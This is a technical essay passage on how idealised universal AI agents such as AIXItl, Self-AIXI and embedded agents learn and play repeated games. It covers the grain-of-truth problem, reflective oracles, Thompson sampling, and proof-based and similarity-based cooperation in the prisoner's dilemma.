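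In the second game, the agent can cooperate or exploit its opponent, but it needs a long computation to find out how to exploit. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If the agent exploits a cooperating opponent, it gets 3 and the opponent gets 0. If the opponent defects, both get 1 whatever the agent does. The opponent can measure the waste heat from the agent's computation, and it defects whenever the agent's machine heats up. The agent therefore does best by cooperating without doing the computation, which gets it 2. AIXItl runs up to $2^l$ programs before every action, even when it is going to cooperate, so its machine is always hot, the opponent defects, and AIXItl gets 1.

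### Is the design at fault, or the wiring?

Critics of the first game replied that the result depends on how the builder connected AIXItl to the robot's body. Any program, however intelligent, would also fail in a robot wired without the command to move right. One critic described wiring that would let AIXItl choose new programs for the robot without losing its own program.

1. The robot sends its current state to AIXItl, which runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the robot's real one.
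2. AIXItl's action is a complete new program for the robot.
3. The robot stores a backup of AIXItl where the new program cannot reach it.
4. The robot runs the new program, which must be in a language that guarantees it will finish, and then reloads AIXItl from the backup.

The opponent inspects only eight registers, so the backup could be stored elsewhere in memory. AIXItl could then install the required program, and could learn to do so by trial and error because a bad program would not destroy it. However, AIXItl would not know that its survival depended on the backup, and a stricter opponent could refuse to trade with a robot that had one.

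The games' author had anticipated a simpler repair, letting AIXItl's output overwrite its own program directly. He answered that after the first rewrite the result would no longer be AIXItl, so none of the proofs about AIXItl would apply. This is a good objection to direct rewriting, but the backup largely avoids it because the same AIXItl returns each time. He also accepted that some variant could probably be trained to win, but thought this was a roundabout way to study self-modification when researchers could start from a model designed for it.

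Another reply was that the programmer of the short winning program knew the rules of the game and wrote them in. Any agent that started without that knowledge and could rewrite itself freely, whether or not it was based on AIXI, would almost certainly make itself useless before it learned what the opponent wanted. The author agreed that the winning program was hardly a rational agent, but argued that a capable learner should be able to work out the trade after enough repetitions, especially since it can read the opponent's code, whereas no amount of experience would help AIXItl as he had wired it.

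The reply is correct that the short program's success isn't evidence of a better way to learn. But that doesn't justify AIXItl's failure, which would occur even if AIXItl had complete information about the rules. The trade shows that a guarantee about the choice of actions is of little use when the opponent responds to something other than actions. The failure comes mainly from how the agent and its environment are connected, and connecting them differently can remove it.

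Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI as believing that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, so its planning formula assumes that the same maximisation will choose every later action. An agent with this formula can learn that a certain output leads to \$100, but it can't correctly represent a future in which a different program chooses its moves. This limitation is built into the design, but it does little harm while the backup is in place, because AIXItl can treat each new program as one long action. Without the backup, the agent has no reason to protect the program that does its planning.

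The heat is due more directly to the design, because AIXItl does its computationally heavy search before it chooses anything, and it cannot choose to search less. Rewiring only partly helps. If AIXItl could install a simple program that cooperated for 99 rounds before the backup reloaded, it would overheat in only one round out of 100 and average 1.99 points, but choosing to install that program would still require the search that produces the heat.

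Some critics pointed out that people cannot rewrite their brains at will or stop them from giving off heat either. The author replied that a human limitation is no reason to accept the same one in an ideal agent. Another commenter suggested that the agent could run hot all the time, so that the opponent could learn nothing from its temperature. An opponent that cared only about its score would then do better to cooperate with a hot machine, provided the agent cooperated more than half the time. The author answered that this fails if the opponent has already committed to defecting against heat. If the opponent has not, AIXItl's inability to cool down serves as a commitment of its own, and the opponent has to adapt.

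## What happens when two such agents try to learn each other?

A learning agent has a fixed strategy to learn if its opponent commits to one, but when both players learn, each changes its play in response to the other. A learner still follows a strategy, and an agent can learn to predict it if that strategy is in the agent's hypothesis class. Each of the two learners therefore needs the other's strategy in its class. But each strategy is a best reply to a whole class of hypotheses, and such a reply is usually more complex than anything in the class. When two AIξ agents played each other in 2005, neither agent's class contained a learner. Game theorists use the term "grain-of-truth problem" for the problem of finding a large class that contains its own best replies.

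### What a grain of truth achieves

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, considered an infinitely repeated game in which players know their own payoffs, discount the future and play a best reply to their beliefs about the others. Those beliefs can be almost entirely wrong. If $\sigma$ is the opponent's real strategy, it is enough that the player's belief has the form

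$$\alpha\,\sigma+(1-\alpha)\,\sigma',\qquad \alpha>0,$$

where $\sigma'$ can be any other strategy or mixture of strategies. Kalai and Lehrer call this a grain of truth. If every player's beliefs contain one, their forecasts of future play become accurate, and play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than a small ε by changing strategy. Players don't have to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

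The forecasts improve for the same reason that AIξ's do, with $\alpha$ as the starting weight of the truth. Beliefs about moves that nobody tries can also stay wrong, as they can for AIξ. Two players might cooperate forever in a prisoner's dilemma because each wrongly believes that the other would never forgive a defection. The theorem still holds, because two patient players who really were unforgiving would be in equilibrium and make the same moves.

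The repeated prisoner's dilemma has a small class of strategies with a grain of truth. Each strategy cooperates until some round $t$, which can be infinite, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. A player that believes its opponent's strategy is in this class has no reason to cooperate after a defection, so it only has to decide when, if ever, to defect first, and its own strategy is therefore also in the class. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, and the player thinks the opponent will start defecting in the next round with probability $q$ and will otherwise cooperate until provoked. Defecting now is worth 13 points and continuing to cooperate is worth $30-18.9q$, so the player keeps cooperating unless $q$ exceeds about 0.9. Two such players either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever, depending on their priors.

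*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* points out that if tit for tat is added, this class no longer contains every best response to its own members. After a defection, the opponent might now be one who forgives, so the best response can be to cooperate once as a test and stop cooperating if the test fails. Neither tit for tat nor any of the unforgiving strategies does this.

### Why the best reply escapes the class

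Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that this difficulty is common. In one of his examples, two players of Matching Pennies each believe that the other always shows heads, always shows tails or tosses a fair coin. A player who sees heads round after round should start to exploit it, but none of the three strategies adapts to the opponent's play, so the best reply is outside the class of strategies each player expects from the other.

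One best reply is to pick a side for the first round and then stay with whichever side beats the opponent's first move. If both players do this, they repeat the same pair of sides from the second round on, and one player always loses. That player has seen the opponent change sides after the first round, which only the coin hypothesis allows, so it concludes that it faces a coin and that no other move would do better.

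A larger class doesn't necessarily help. Every deterministic strategy in Matching Pennies loses to an opponent that simulates it and picks the winning side. Nachbar later named this opponent the strategy's "evil twin". If a class includes every strategy up to some level of complexity, it also includes their twins, because a twin needs only a few more lines of code than the strategy it simulates. A player who could learn to predict the twin would eventually notice that its own strategy was losing, so that strategy can't be a best reply to beliefs that allow such learning. Even the class of all strategies doesn't solve the problem, because no belief lets a player learn to predict every one of them.

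Nachbar's theorem covers games in which no action is weakly dominant, meaning at least as good as every alternative whatever the opponent does. It also requires the classes of strategies to be "neutral", so a class can't, for example, include a strategy but exclude a trivial variant of it. If players are impatient enough, no belief lets a player both learn to predict every strategy in such a class and find a best reply inside it. In Matching Pennies, rock-paper-scissors and the Battle of the Sexes, this is true at any level of patience. Nachbar (1997) concludes that each player will choose a strategy that the opponent was certain would not occur. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extends the result to players who randomise and only approximately optimise.

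Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that for convergence, players need only be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy in the class. He shows that this weaker condition can hold in many of the games Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games.

The prisoner's dilemma falls outside Nachbar's theorem because defection is dominant in each round. But AIXI and its bounded approximations have trouble meeting both of Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. AIXI plays a best reply to its beliefs, but those beliefs leave out another AIXI. AIXItl's mixture includes AIXItl, but AIXItl's choice may not be a best reply to the mixture. MC-AIXI-CTW approximates a best reply to its beliefs, but those beliefs are about opponents with limited memory, and its own moves depend on counts from the whole game.

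### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

Suppose two programs know each other's code, and each tries to predict the other by running it. The first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will finish, doesn't help, because it can't tell whether programs that use the oracle itself will finish. A stronger oracle could, but it would have the same limit with programs that use the stronger oracle. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes the same regress for universal prediction, where the best predictor for the class of hypotheses defined by any ordinary oracle needs a more powerful oracle.

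Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, ended the regress with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. It works as follows.

1. A program gives the oracle another program $M$ and a probability $p$, and asks whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. $M$ may toss coins and may consult the same oracle.
2. If the probability is greater than $p$, the oracle answers yes. If it is smaller, the oracle answers no.
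3. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer either way, or choose at random.

By asking about different values of $p$, a program can find $M$'s probability to any precision without running $M$.

The natural way to cause a contradiction is to write a program that queries the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where the oracle is allowed to randomise. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a single oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

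An agent can use this oracle to choose between two actions. Let $u(1)$ and $u(0)$ be the expected payoffs of the actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}$$

and asks whether this is greater than 1/2. It takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. The answer always favours the better action, and it can be random only if the two are equally good.

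In Matching Pennies, let $x$ be the probability that the first player, who wants a match, shows heads, and $y$ the probability that the second player does. If a win scores 1, a loss scores 0, and heads is action 1, the expression equals $y$ for the first player and $1-x$ for the second. If $y$ were above 1/2, the first player would always show heads. The second would then always show tails, making $y$ zero. A value of $y$ below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, so $y$ must be 1/2, and the same reasoning gives $x=1/2$. Like AIξ, these agents have no motive to randomise, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers to ties.

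The same reasoning works in any one-shot game. Each agent gives positive probability only to actions that are best given the other players' probabilities, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues also proved the converse, that for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it. In Stag Hunt, for example, both players hunt the stag under one oracle and chase rabbits under another.

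### A class that contains its own best replies

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* uses the reflective oracle to build a class for learning agents, consisting of everything a program can generate with random bits and access to one fixed reflective oracle. If a program might never finish, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs. The class includes every computable opponent, such as tit for tat, and also contains best replies to its own members.

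1. The oracle gives the probabilities of every program in the class, so a single program can combine them into a weighted mixture, and that mixture is in the class too.
2. A program can plan with the mixture as AIXI does, looking far enough ahead that discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible. The oracle compares the actions and settles ties.
3. That planner is itself a program with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the class.

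Nachbar's result doesn't apply to this class because the class violates one of its assumptions. Nachbar requires that for every randomising strategy in a class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only makes moves the randomising one might make. This class contains a strategy that goes through a list of all programs, one per round, queries the oracle for what that round's program would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is somewhere on the list, so each one makes a move in some round that the list-following strategy never would.

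Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved another impossibility result in 2001. If someone adds a small random real number to each payoff in a game such as Matching Pennies, two actions almost never have exactly equal values, so rational players stop randomising and can't learn to predict each other. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, answer that programs can't represent arbitrary real numbers. The oracle's choices about programs that never finish also shift the mixture just enough to make the two values exactly equal.

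The 2016 paper stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem followed immediately for players with beliefs over this class. Wyeth and colleagues found that it had neither constructed the required class of strategies nor proved the claim, and they did both. Their result covers computable repeated games in which the players know the payoffs and see every move. If each player plays a best reply to a universal mixture over the class, play almost surely comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, both players come to randomise evenly. Wyeth and colleagues also corrected the earlier claim that players must know the others are Bayesian.

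Two later papers develop parts of this theory. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) relies on a step like Kalai and Lehrer's, which shows that if players reply almost optimally to beliefs that nearly match actual play, they play nearly as they would in some approximate equilibrium. Kusum proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle can learn a rule that governs only part of a sequence, such as every second bit repeating the one before, even if the remaining bits follow no computable pattern. The ordinary universal mixture can fail to learn such a rule. An opponent might also be predictable only after certain outcomes, but Kusum's theorems cover prediction, not the choice of moves.

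### When the players don't know the game

A grain of truth isn't enough for agents to reach an equilibrium if they must also learn the rules and payoffs. The 2016 paper gives an example in which two Bayesian agents play Matching Pennies without knowing that this is the game. One shows heads, heads, tails over and over, and the other always shows heads. The first wins two rounds in three. The second could win every round by showing the opposite side each time, but both agents have dogmatic priors that make them expect a bad outcome if they depart from their policies, so they never reach an equilibrium even though their beliefs contain a grain of truth.

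The same construction could make two agents cooperate forever in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would expect defecting to leave it worse off. Each would get 3 points a round, even though it could get 4 by defecting, since the same expectation would keep its opponent from retaliating.

Thompson sampling adds the missing exploration. The agent repeats three steps.

1. It draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, with likelier environments drawn more often.
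2. It acts as if that environment were the real one, for long enough to cover all but a small fraction of the discounted future. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a fraction of 1 per cent, this takes 44 rounds.
3. It updates its beliefs on what happened and draws again. The fraction shrinks towards zero, so the periods grow longer.

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that the expected gap between the agent's future reward and the best it could still get shrinks to zero. The main theorem of 2016 applies whenever every agent has this property over the whole class of environments, and the game and all the agents' policies are computable with the same reflective oracle. Then for every $\varepsilon>0$, the probability that a given agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best reply to the others tends to 1. The agents need not know at the start that other players exist. Wyeth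 and colleagues add that the prior weights must sum to 1 and be computable to any precision with the oracle, since otherwise the agent might fail to draw an environment.

| | Known repeated game | Unknown game |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Bayesian best repliers | Thompson samplers |
| What they learn | The opponents' strategies | The game and the opponents' strategies |
| Result | Play resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium | Each policy is probably an ε-best reply |

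*A Model-Free Universal AI* proves a similar result for AIQI, the agent that predicts total rewards without modelling its environment. If all players are AIQI agents with suitable classes of predictors, their policies almost surely converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium.

### What this implies for the prisoner's dilemma

In a single round, the oracle-based agents defect, even against a copy. With payoffs divided by 4, defecting is always worth 0.25 more than cooperating. If defecting is action 1, the agent asks the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability $(0.25+1)/2=0.625$, and the oracle always answers yes. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents use causal decision theory. Each evaluates an action by changing its own output without changing how the other player's program chooses its move, so it can defect even when it knows that the opponent runs the same program.

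The repeated game has many equilibria, including one where both players always defect. If $\gamma$ exceeds 1/3, the same threshold as against tit for tat, it is also an equilibrium for each player to cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. When players are patient, equilibria can also be as unequal as the outcome with the leader who cooperates in only two rounds out of five.

None of the convergence theorems favours the cooperative equilibria. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, says that two Thompson samplers might not converge to cooperation, because always defecting is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

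Thompson sampling's exploration can destroy cooperation. If the agent samples the hypothesis that its opponent always cooperates, it defects for the whole period, and an unforgiving opponent will never cooperate again. The agent is still optimal in the theorem's sense, because optimality there depends on how its reward compares with the best available given the actual history, and that best is now only 1 point a round.

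Playing against a copy doesn't make cooperation much more likely. The class for unknown games includes the matching rule, under which the opponent always makes the same move as the agent in the same round. But the theorems assume that players draw their moves independently given the past. Two Thompson samplers running the same program will sometimes draw different environments and make different moves, which refutes the rule. In the known repeated game, the independence assumption excludes the matching rule from the agents' beliefs.

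### How far this is from a machine

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but the 2016 paper proves that one such oracle is limit-computable, meaning that for each question a program can print a series of guesses that approaches the right answer. The program lists all possible questions in order and searches in stages.

1. At stage $k$, it proposes a probability of answering yes to each of the first $k$ questions, using only multiples of $2^{-k}$.
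2. It runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps and checks whether the proposed answers contradict the results so far.
3. If they pass, it moves to stage $k+1$, refines the old answers and adds a new one. If no refinement passes, it backs up and tries another proposal.

For any given question, the program backs up only finitely often, so its answer eventually settles down. Nobody can tell when this has happened.

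The same is true of the agents that rely on the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues extended the construction to games with more than two actions, and their Thompson samplers are also limit-computable. There is no known bound on how long these agents take to compute even a single move, whereas AIXItl takes a fixed $t\cdot2^l$ steps per move.

The search also quickly becomes unmanageable. By stage 10, each of ten questions has 1,025 possible answers, giving about $10^{30}$ combinations. A machine with fixed time and memory could stop at some stage and use the provisional answers, but the theorems do not establish how close to equilibrium its play would be.

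Two such machines would also have to give the same answers. Wyeth and colleagues call it a critical assumption that all players share one oracle. They find this hard to justify for people, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture. In a single round of Chicken, for example, one oracle leads the first player to defect and the second to yield, and another leads them to do the opposite. If each player consults the oracle that favours it, both defect and get nothing.

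## Can a universal agent that models itself cooperate with its copy?

Agents with a reflective oracle can learn to predict one another, but in a single round they defect against a copy because they don't treat their own choice as evidence about the other player's. Since 2023, researchers have defined several universal agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Self-prediction changes how an agent plays its copy only if the agent treats its own move as evidence about the copy's.

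### Self-AIXI

AIXI chooses an action by planning every later action too. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) replaces most of this planning with prediction. Its agent, Self-AIXI, has a mixture of environments, ξ, and a mixture of policies that it might be following, ζ. It updates ξ on its percepts and ζ on its own past actions. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will behave as ζ predicts afterwards.

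Self-AIXI therefore optimises only one move at a time. Each choice improves on the predicted behaviour by one step, and ζ comes to predict these improvements, so the next choice starts from a better prediction. Catt and colleagues proved that the agent's expected reward converges to AIXI's under two conditions. First, ζ must assign some weight to the policy the agent actually follows, a condition known as a grain of truth. Second, the loss from behaving as ζ predicts, instead of optimally, must not be much larger after an unusual action than after the agent's normal ones.

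Catt and colleagues did not construct a class that meets the first condition, but later work built one using reflective oracles. The second condition has been harder to meet. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, illustrates the difficulty with an agent that wants to reach another island and swims very well. Once in the water, it could swim or let itself drown. If it isn't sure that it would swim, it may never jump in and so never find out. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that universal mixtures can have this problem. For any fixed number of planning steps, there is a universal machine and a computable environment for which the agent never comes to act optimally by its own beliefs.

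The two islands example has a counterpart in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the opponent cooperates only after two cooperative moves in a row, the agent knows this, and its discount factor is 0.9. Cooperating from now on is worth 24.3 points and defecting from now on is worth 10, so AIXI would cooperate. Now suppose Self-AIXI has defected for so long that ζ predicts only defection. It values defecting at 10 and a cooperative move at 9, because it expects to defect in the next round and so never get the opponent to cooperate. It therefore defects, as ζ predicted. An agent that planned two moves before relying on ζ would value cooperating twice at about 10.5, and would do so.

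Self-AIXI's model of itself has no effect when the agent plays a single round against a copy, because the agent keeps its beliefs about its own policy separate from its beliefs about its environment. Like AIXI, it can still learn from experience that the opponent's moves match its own.

### Joint AIXI

Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter define, removes the separation. It uses one universal mixture for the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if a single program had printed both. To forecast the percept after an action $a$, it first treats $a$ as one more observed symbol. If $h$ is the history and $w_i$ the starting weight of hypothesis $\nu_i$, the weight becomes

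$$w_i(h,a)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h,a)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(h,a)}.$$

Hypotheses that predicted the action gain weight, and hypotheses that ruled it out disappear. The agent then plans with the resulting forecasts.

In a single-round example with four hypotheses, Joint AIXI gives a weight of 0.4 to a world in which both players cooperate, 0.4 to one in which both defect, and 0.1 to each of the two worlds in which their moves differ. When it considers cooperating, it drops the worlds in which it defects, so the probability that the opponent cooperates becomes 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. When it considers defecting, that probability is 0.2. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2.4 points and defecting 1.6, so it cooperates. Neither player influences the other in any of these worlds.

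It is less clear whether joint AIXI would ever arrive at such beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter tested it on a very simple environment, which returns the agent's last action, 0 or 1, as its reward. In a prisoner's dilemma, this is the matching rule. They showed that for some sequences of actions, the probability the joint mixture assigns to the correct next percept does not converge to 1, and the probability it assigns to the whole series of correct percepts falls to zero. AIXI's mixture avoids this problem because its hypotheses take the actions as given. In the joint mixture, a program must also predict the actions, so a program with the simple percept rule can get less weight than programs that predict the actions better.

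An action sequence that causes this failure cannot be computable. Joint AIXI might still produce one, because it is more powerful than any program in its mixture, so its behaviour may lie outside its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter point out that it might never do so, and nobody has shown that it does. A bounded agent chooses its moves with a program and perhaps some coin tosses, so against a computable opponent it has probability zero of producing such a sequence. The difficulty for a bounded agent is instead that it can't compute the mixture.

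The positive result depends on a small change to how the agent uses the mixture's probabilities. These can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. If the agent rescales them at each step to add up to 1, it learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes, including the rule that its copy's move matches its own. Whether rescaling also works for stochastic environments is an open question.

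Wyeth removes the learning problem by giving the joint mixture a reflective oracle, so that its hypotheses include the agent's own behaviour. He expects evidence from the agent's own actions to affect how it plays against copies, possibly with an oracle chosen to favour cooperation, but as of July 2025 he had not studied such games. He also found that the joint mixture and Self-AIXI's separate mixtures agree up to a constant factor if both have the oracle. In the long run, Self-AIXI can learn that its actions and environment are linked, and the joint agent can learn that they aren't. However, the constant may be large enough to determine how either agent plays its first few rounds.

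### An agent inside the universe it predicts

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds a theory of games on the same idea. The agent's hypotheses are "universes", programs that produce both its actions and its percepts. A universe may contain other agents that predict this one. The agent updates on its own actions and chooses by action-evidential decision theory, so it acts as if its choice determined which universe it is in.

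The main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that don't know they are identical. Each cares only about the current round, so the prospect of later rewards can't explain any cooperation. Each starts with a probability α that the other player runs the same policy, and $1-α$ that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same population of deterministic policies. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a policy drawn from this population defects $k$ times in a row against a player who also defects. Under the first hypothesis, one draw has to account for $k$ rounds of mutual defection. Under the second, two draws do, so the probability is $m_k^2$. Bayes' rule then gives

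$$P(\text{copy}\mid k\text{ mutual defections})=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

With the payoffs used so far, the agent cooperates once the probability that it faces a copy exceeds 1/3. The paper's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 raise this threshold to 1/2. Suppose the probability starts at α = 0.1, a tenth of the other possible opponents always defect against a defector, and each round rules out half of the rest. The probability of a copy then rises from 0.10 to 0.17, 0.25 and 0.34, so both agents defect for three rounds and cooperate from the fourth on. If α were 0.04, the probability would level off at about 0.29, and they would defect forever.

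The same paper shows that an agent with no model of itself can also cooperate in this way if it assigns probability α to the matching rule. The formula is the same, but the embedded agent treats its own cooperation as evidence that the opponent cooperates, not as a cause of it.

The case for embedding then depends on how α is set. The paper argues that a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, so a preference for simple hypotheses favours a large α. This holds when a copy is compared with any one unrelated program. If each program takes 100 bits, the pair of copies gets about $2^{100}$ times the weight of a given unrelated pair. But there are also about $2^{100}$ unrelated programs of that length, and their combined weight is about the same as the copy's. α therefore depends on the length of the instruction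 to run the same program again. If that takes five bits, α is roughly 1/32, and the agents will cooperate only if fewer than about 6 per cent of unrelated programs would go on defecting. AIXI's rule that the opponent repeats its move is also only a few bits long, so embedding gives a better reason to believe that the opponent's move will match the agent's, but does not clearly give that belief more weight.

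A more general theorem concerns the link between an agent's policy $\pi$ and its environment $\nu$. The paper measures their similarity as

$$S=\log_2\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

If a policy and an environment each have a weight of $2^{-100}$ and the pair has a weight of $2^{-110}$, then $S$ is 90 bits. For every universal machine, a prior based on program length contains pairs with an arbitrarily large $S$. Separate beliefs about policy and environment, such as Self-AIXI's, therefore leave out a link that a preference for short programs implies. The theorem doesn't show that this link favours cooperation, and the paper gives examples of priors with strong links that make the same predictions as separate beliefs.

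### What counts as an equilibrium between similar agents

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other players' strategies, which are held fixed. This rules out mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In a "subjective embedded equilibrium", each player instead makes the best reply to its own beliefs, and it may believe that the others' moves vary with its own. These beliefs have to match what happens, but not what would have happened if the player had moved differently.

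If an agent is certain that it will cooperate, its forecast for defecting is undefined because it is conditional on an event of probability zero. The paper handles this with a sequence of beliefs in which both players cooperate with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and both defect with probability $\varepsilon$. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, an agent that defects expects the other to defect too. In the limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the agent still expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Since neither player defects in this equilibrium, they never test their belief that the other would defect too.

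A stricter concept, the "embedded equilibrium", replaces each player's private view of untried actions with a rule that all of them share, such as that the players run the same program. Mutual cooperation is also an embedded equilibrium. So is every Nash equilibrium, including mutual defection, if the shared rule is that the players are independent.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that in repeated games with known payoffs, embedded agents with a grain of truth come to play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. If they also share the same mixture, their play comes to resemble an approximate embedded equilibrium. These theorems allow copies to cooperate but don't guarantee it, and in the example with α, the prior determines whether they do. When the agents don't know the payoffs, subjective embedded equilibrium rules out almost nothing, because any fixed, deterministic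 behaviour by every player is an equilibrium under some set of beliefs.

Treating its own actions as evidence can make an agent's bad beliefs even harder to escape. An ordinary Bayesian agent may avoid an action because it expects punishment, but an embedded agent may also take any departure from its habits as a sign that it lives in a universe with low rewards. Two copies could get stuck in mutual defection this way, because each would take its own cooperation as a bad sign. The paper leaves it to future work to adapt Thompson sampling, or another exploration method, to such agents.

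### What the theory assumes about computation

The convergence theorems hold only if the agent's mixture contains universes in which agents use that same mixture. The paper meets this requirement with reflective oracles and also with a new device, the reflective universal inductor. A program can query the inductor to find out whether the mixture gives the next bit a probability above $p$. The mixture covers all programs that can make such queries, with a limit on the number of queries per program, and the paper proves that a consistent set of answers exists.

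The new device stays closer to ordinary universal prediction because programs that run forever add nothing to its forecasts, whereas a reflective oracle has to assign their missing probability to some outcome. But all agents must use the same prior, and the limit on questions prevents them from planning over an infinite horizon. They approximate such planning by looking further ahead and more accurately as the game goes on.

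None of these agents is computable, and all players have to consult the same oracle or inductor. According to the paper, any practical version, such as a neural network trained to predict sequences, will probably lose the grain of truth. One of the paper's open questions is how much of the theory still holds without it.

Simulations in which Weis and colleagues' self-predicting neural networks learned to cooperate come closest to testing this. Those games had many rounds, so the threat of later punishment could explain the cooperation. Learners that trained only against each other still defected, even though they used the same method, so similarity was evidently not enough to produce cooperation.

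### Cooperation by proof

Two other lines of research reach cooperation in a single round without starting from AIXI. In the first, each player is a program that can read the other's source code. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. It never loses to a defector, but it also defects against a program that behaves exactly as it does if their code differs by even one character.

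Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison with a search for proofs. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in a fixed system of formal logic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. When FairBot plays FairBot, each program's cooperation depends on a proof that the other will cooperate. This seems circular, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that both cooperate. It says that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.

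1. Let S be the statement that two FairBots cooperate with each other.
2. If S were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and would cooperate itself. S would then be true.
3. The formal system can carry out step 2, so it proves "if S is provable, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves S. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The two programs don't have to be identical, or even written in the same style, to cooperate. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. But it does cooperate with a program that always cooperates, which earns it one point less than defecting would. A refinement called PrudentBot also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects, so it exploits unconditional cooperators but still cooperates with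 FairBot and with itself.

These programs are also idealised, because they can search through proofs of any length. Andrew Critch (2019) proved in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* that two FairBots with limited proof searches still cooperate if their limits are large enough. This requirement is much weaker than needing an oracle.

AIXItl searches for proofs, but only about its own candidate programs and before it has any information about an opponent. Giving it the opponent's code and a suitable prover would not turn it into FairBot, because FairBot doesn't maximise its reward move by move. Once FairBot has proved that the opponent will cooperate, defecting would seem to bring 4 points instead of 3. FairBot cooperates anyway because its rule is to cooperate when it finds such a proof, and its opponent cooperates because it can read that rule. A planner that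 treated the proof as a fact about the opponent and chose the best reply would defect, so its copy could never have proved that it would cooperate.

### Cooperation by similarity

Reading a neural network's code and proving things about it is rarely practical. In *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) instead gave the players only a single number that indicates how different their policies are. They proved that this can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to source code.

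For example, suppose that each player chooses a threshold and cooperates if the reported difference is no greater. The report is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate and get 3 points each. A player who lowers its threshold to 0.9 adds 0.1 to both reports. It now cooperates with probability 0.8, but its opponent cooperates with probability 0.9 instead of 1, so its average falls to

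$$1+3\times0.9-0.8=2.9.$$

Lowering the threshold further loses more points, and raising it also loses points. Neither player can gain by changing its threshold alone, so mutual cooperation is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in the choice of thresholds. It is also consistent with causal decision theory, because changing one's policy causes a change in what the opponent sees.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also trained neural networks to play this kind of game. Cooperation was hard to reach from a random initialization, but it helped to first train the networks to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against randomly generated opponents.

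An approximation of AIXI could receive the similarity report as part of its percept, but the report would then be fixed before the agent chose its move. A planner that assumes the opponent's move doesn't depend on its own gains a point by defecting, whatever similarity is reported. The equilibrium depends on choosing the whole policy before the players see the report. A designer or a training process can do this, but expectimax planning chooses one action at a time.

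| Route to cooperation in one round | What it needs | What AIXItl and MC-AIXI-CTW lack |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded prediction | A prior that links the agent's own policy to its opponent's | Any such link, since their beliefs treat the agent's actions only as inputs |
| Proof | The opponent's source code and a prover | A rule for answering proven cooperation with cooperation |
| Similarity | An honest report of how much the policies differ | A way to choose a whole policy before the report arrives |

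### The case for defecting against a copy

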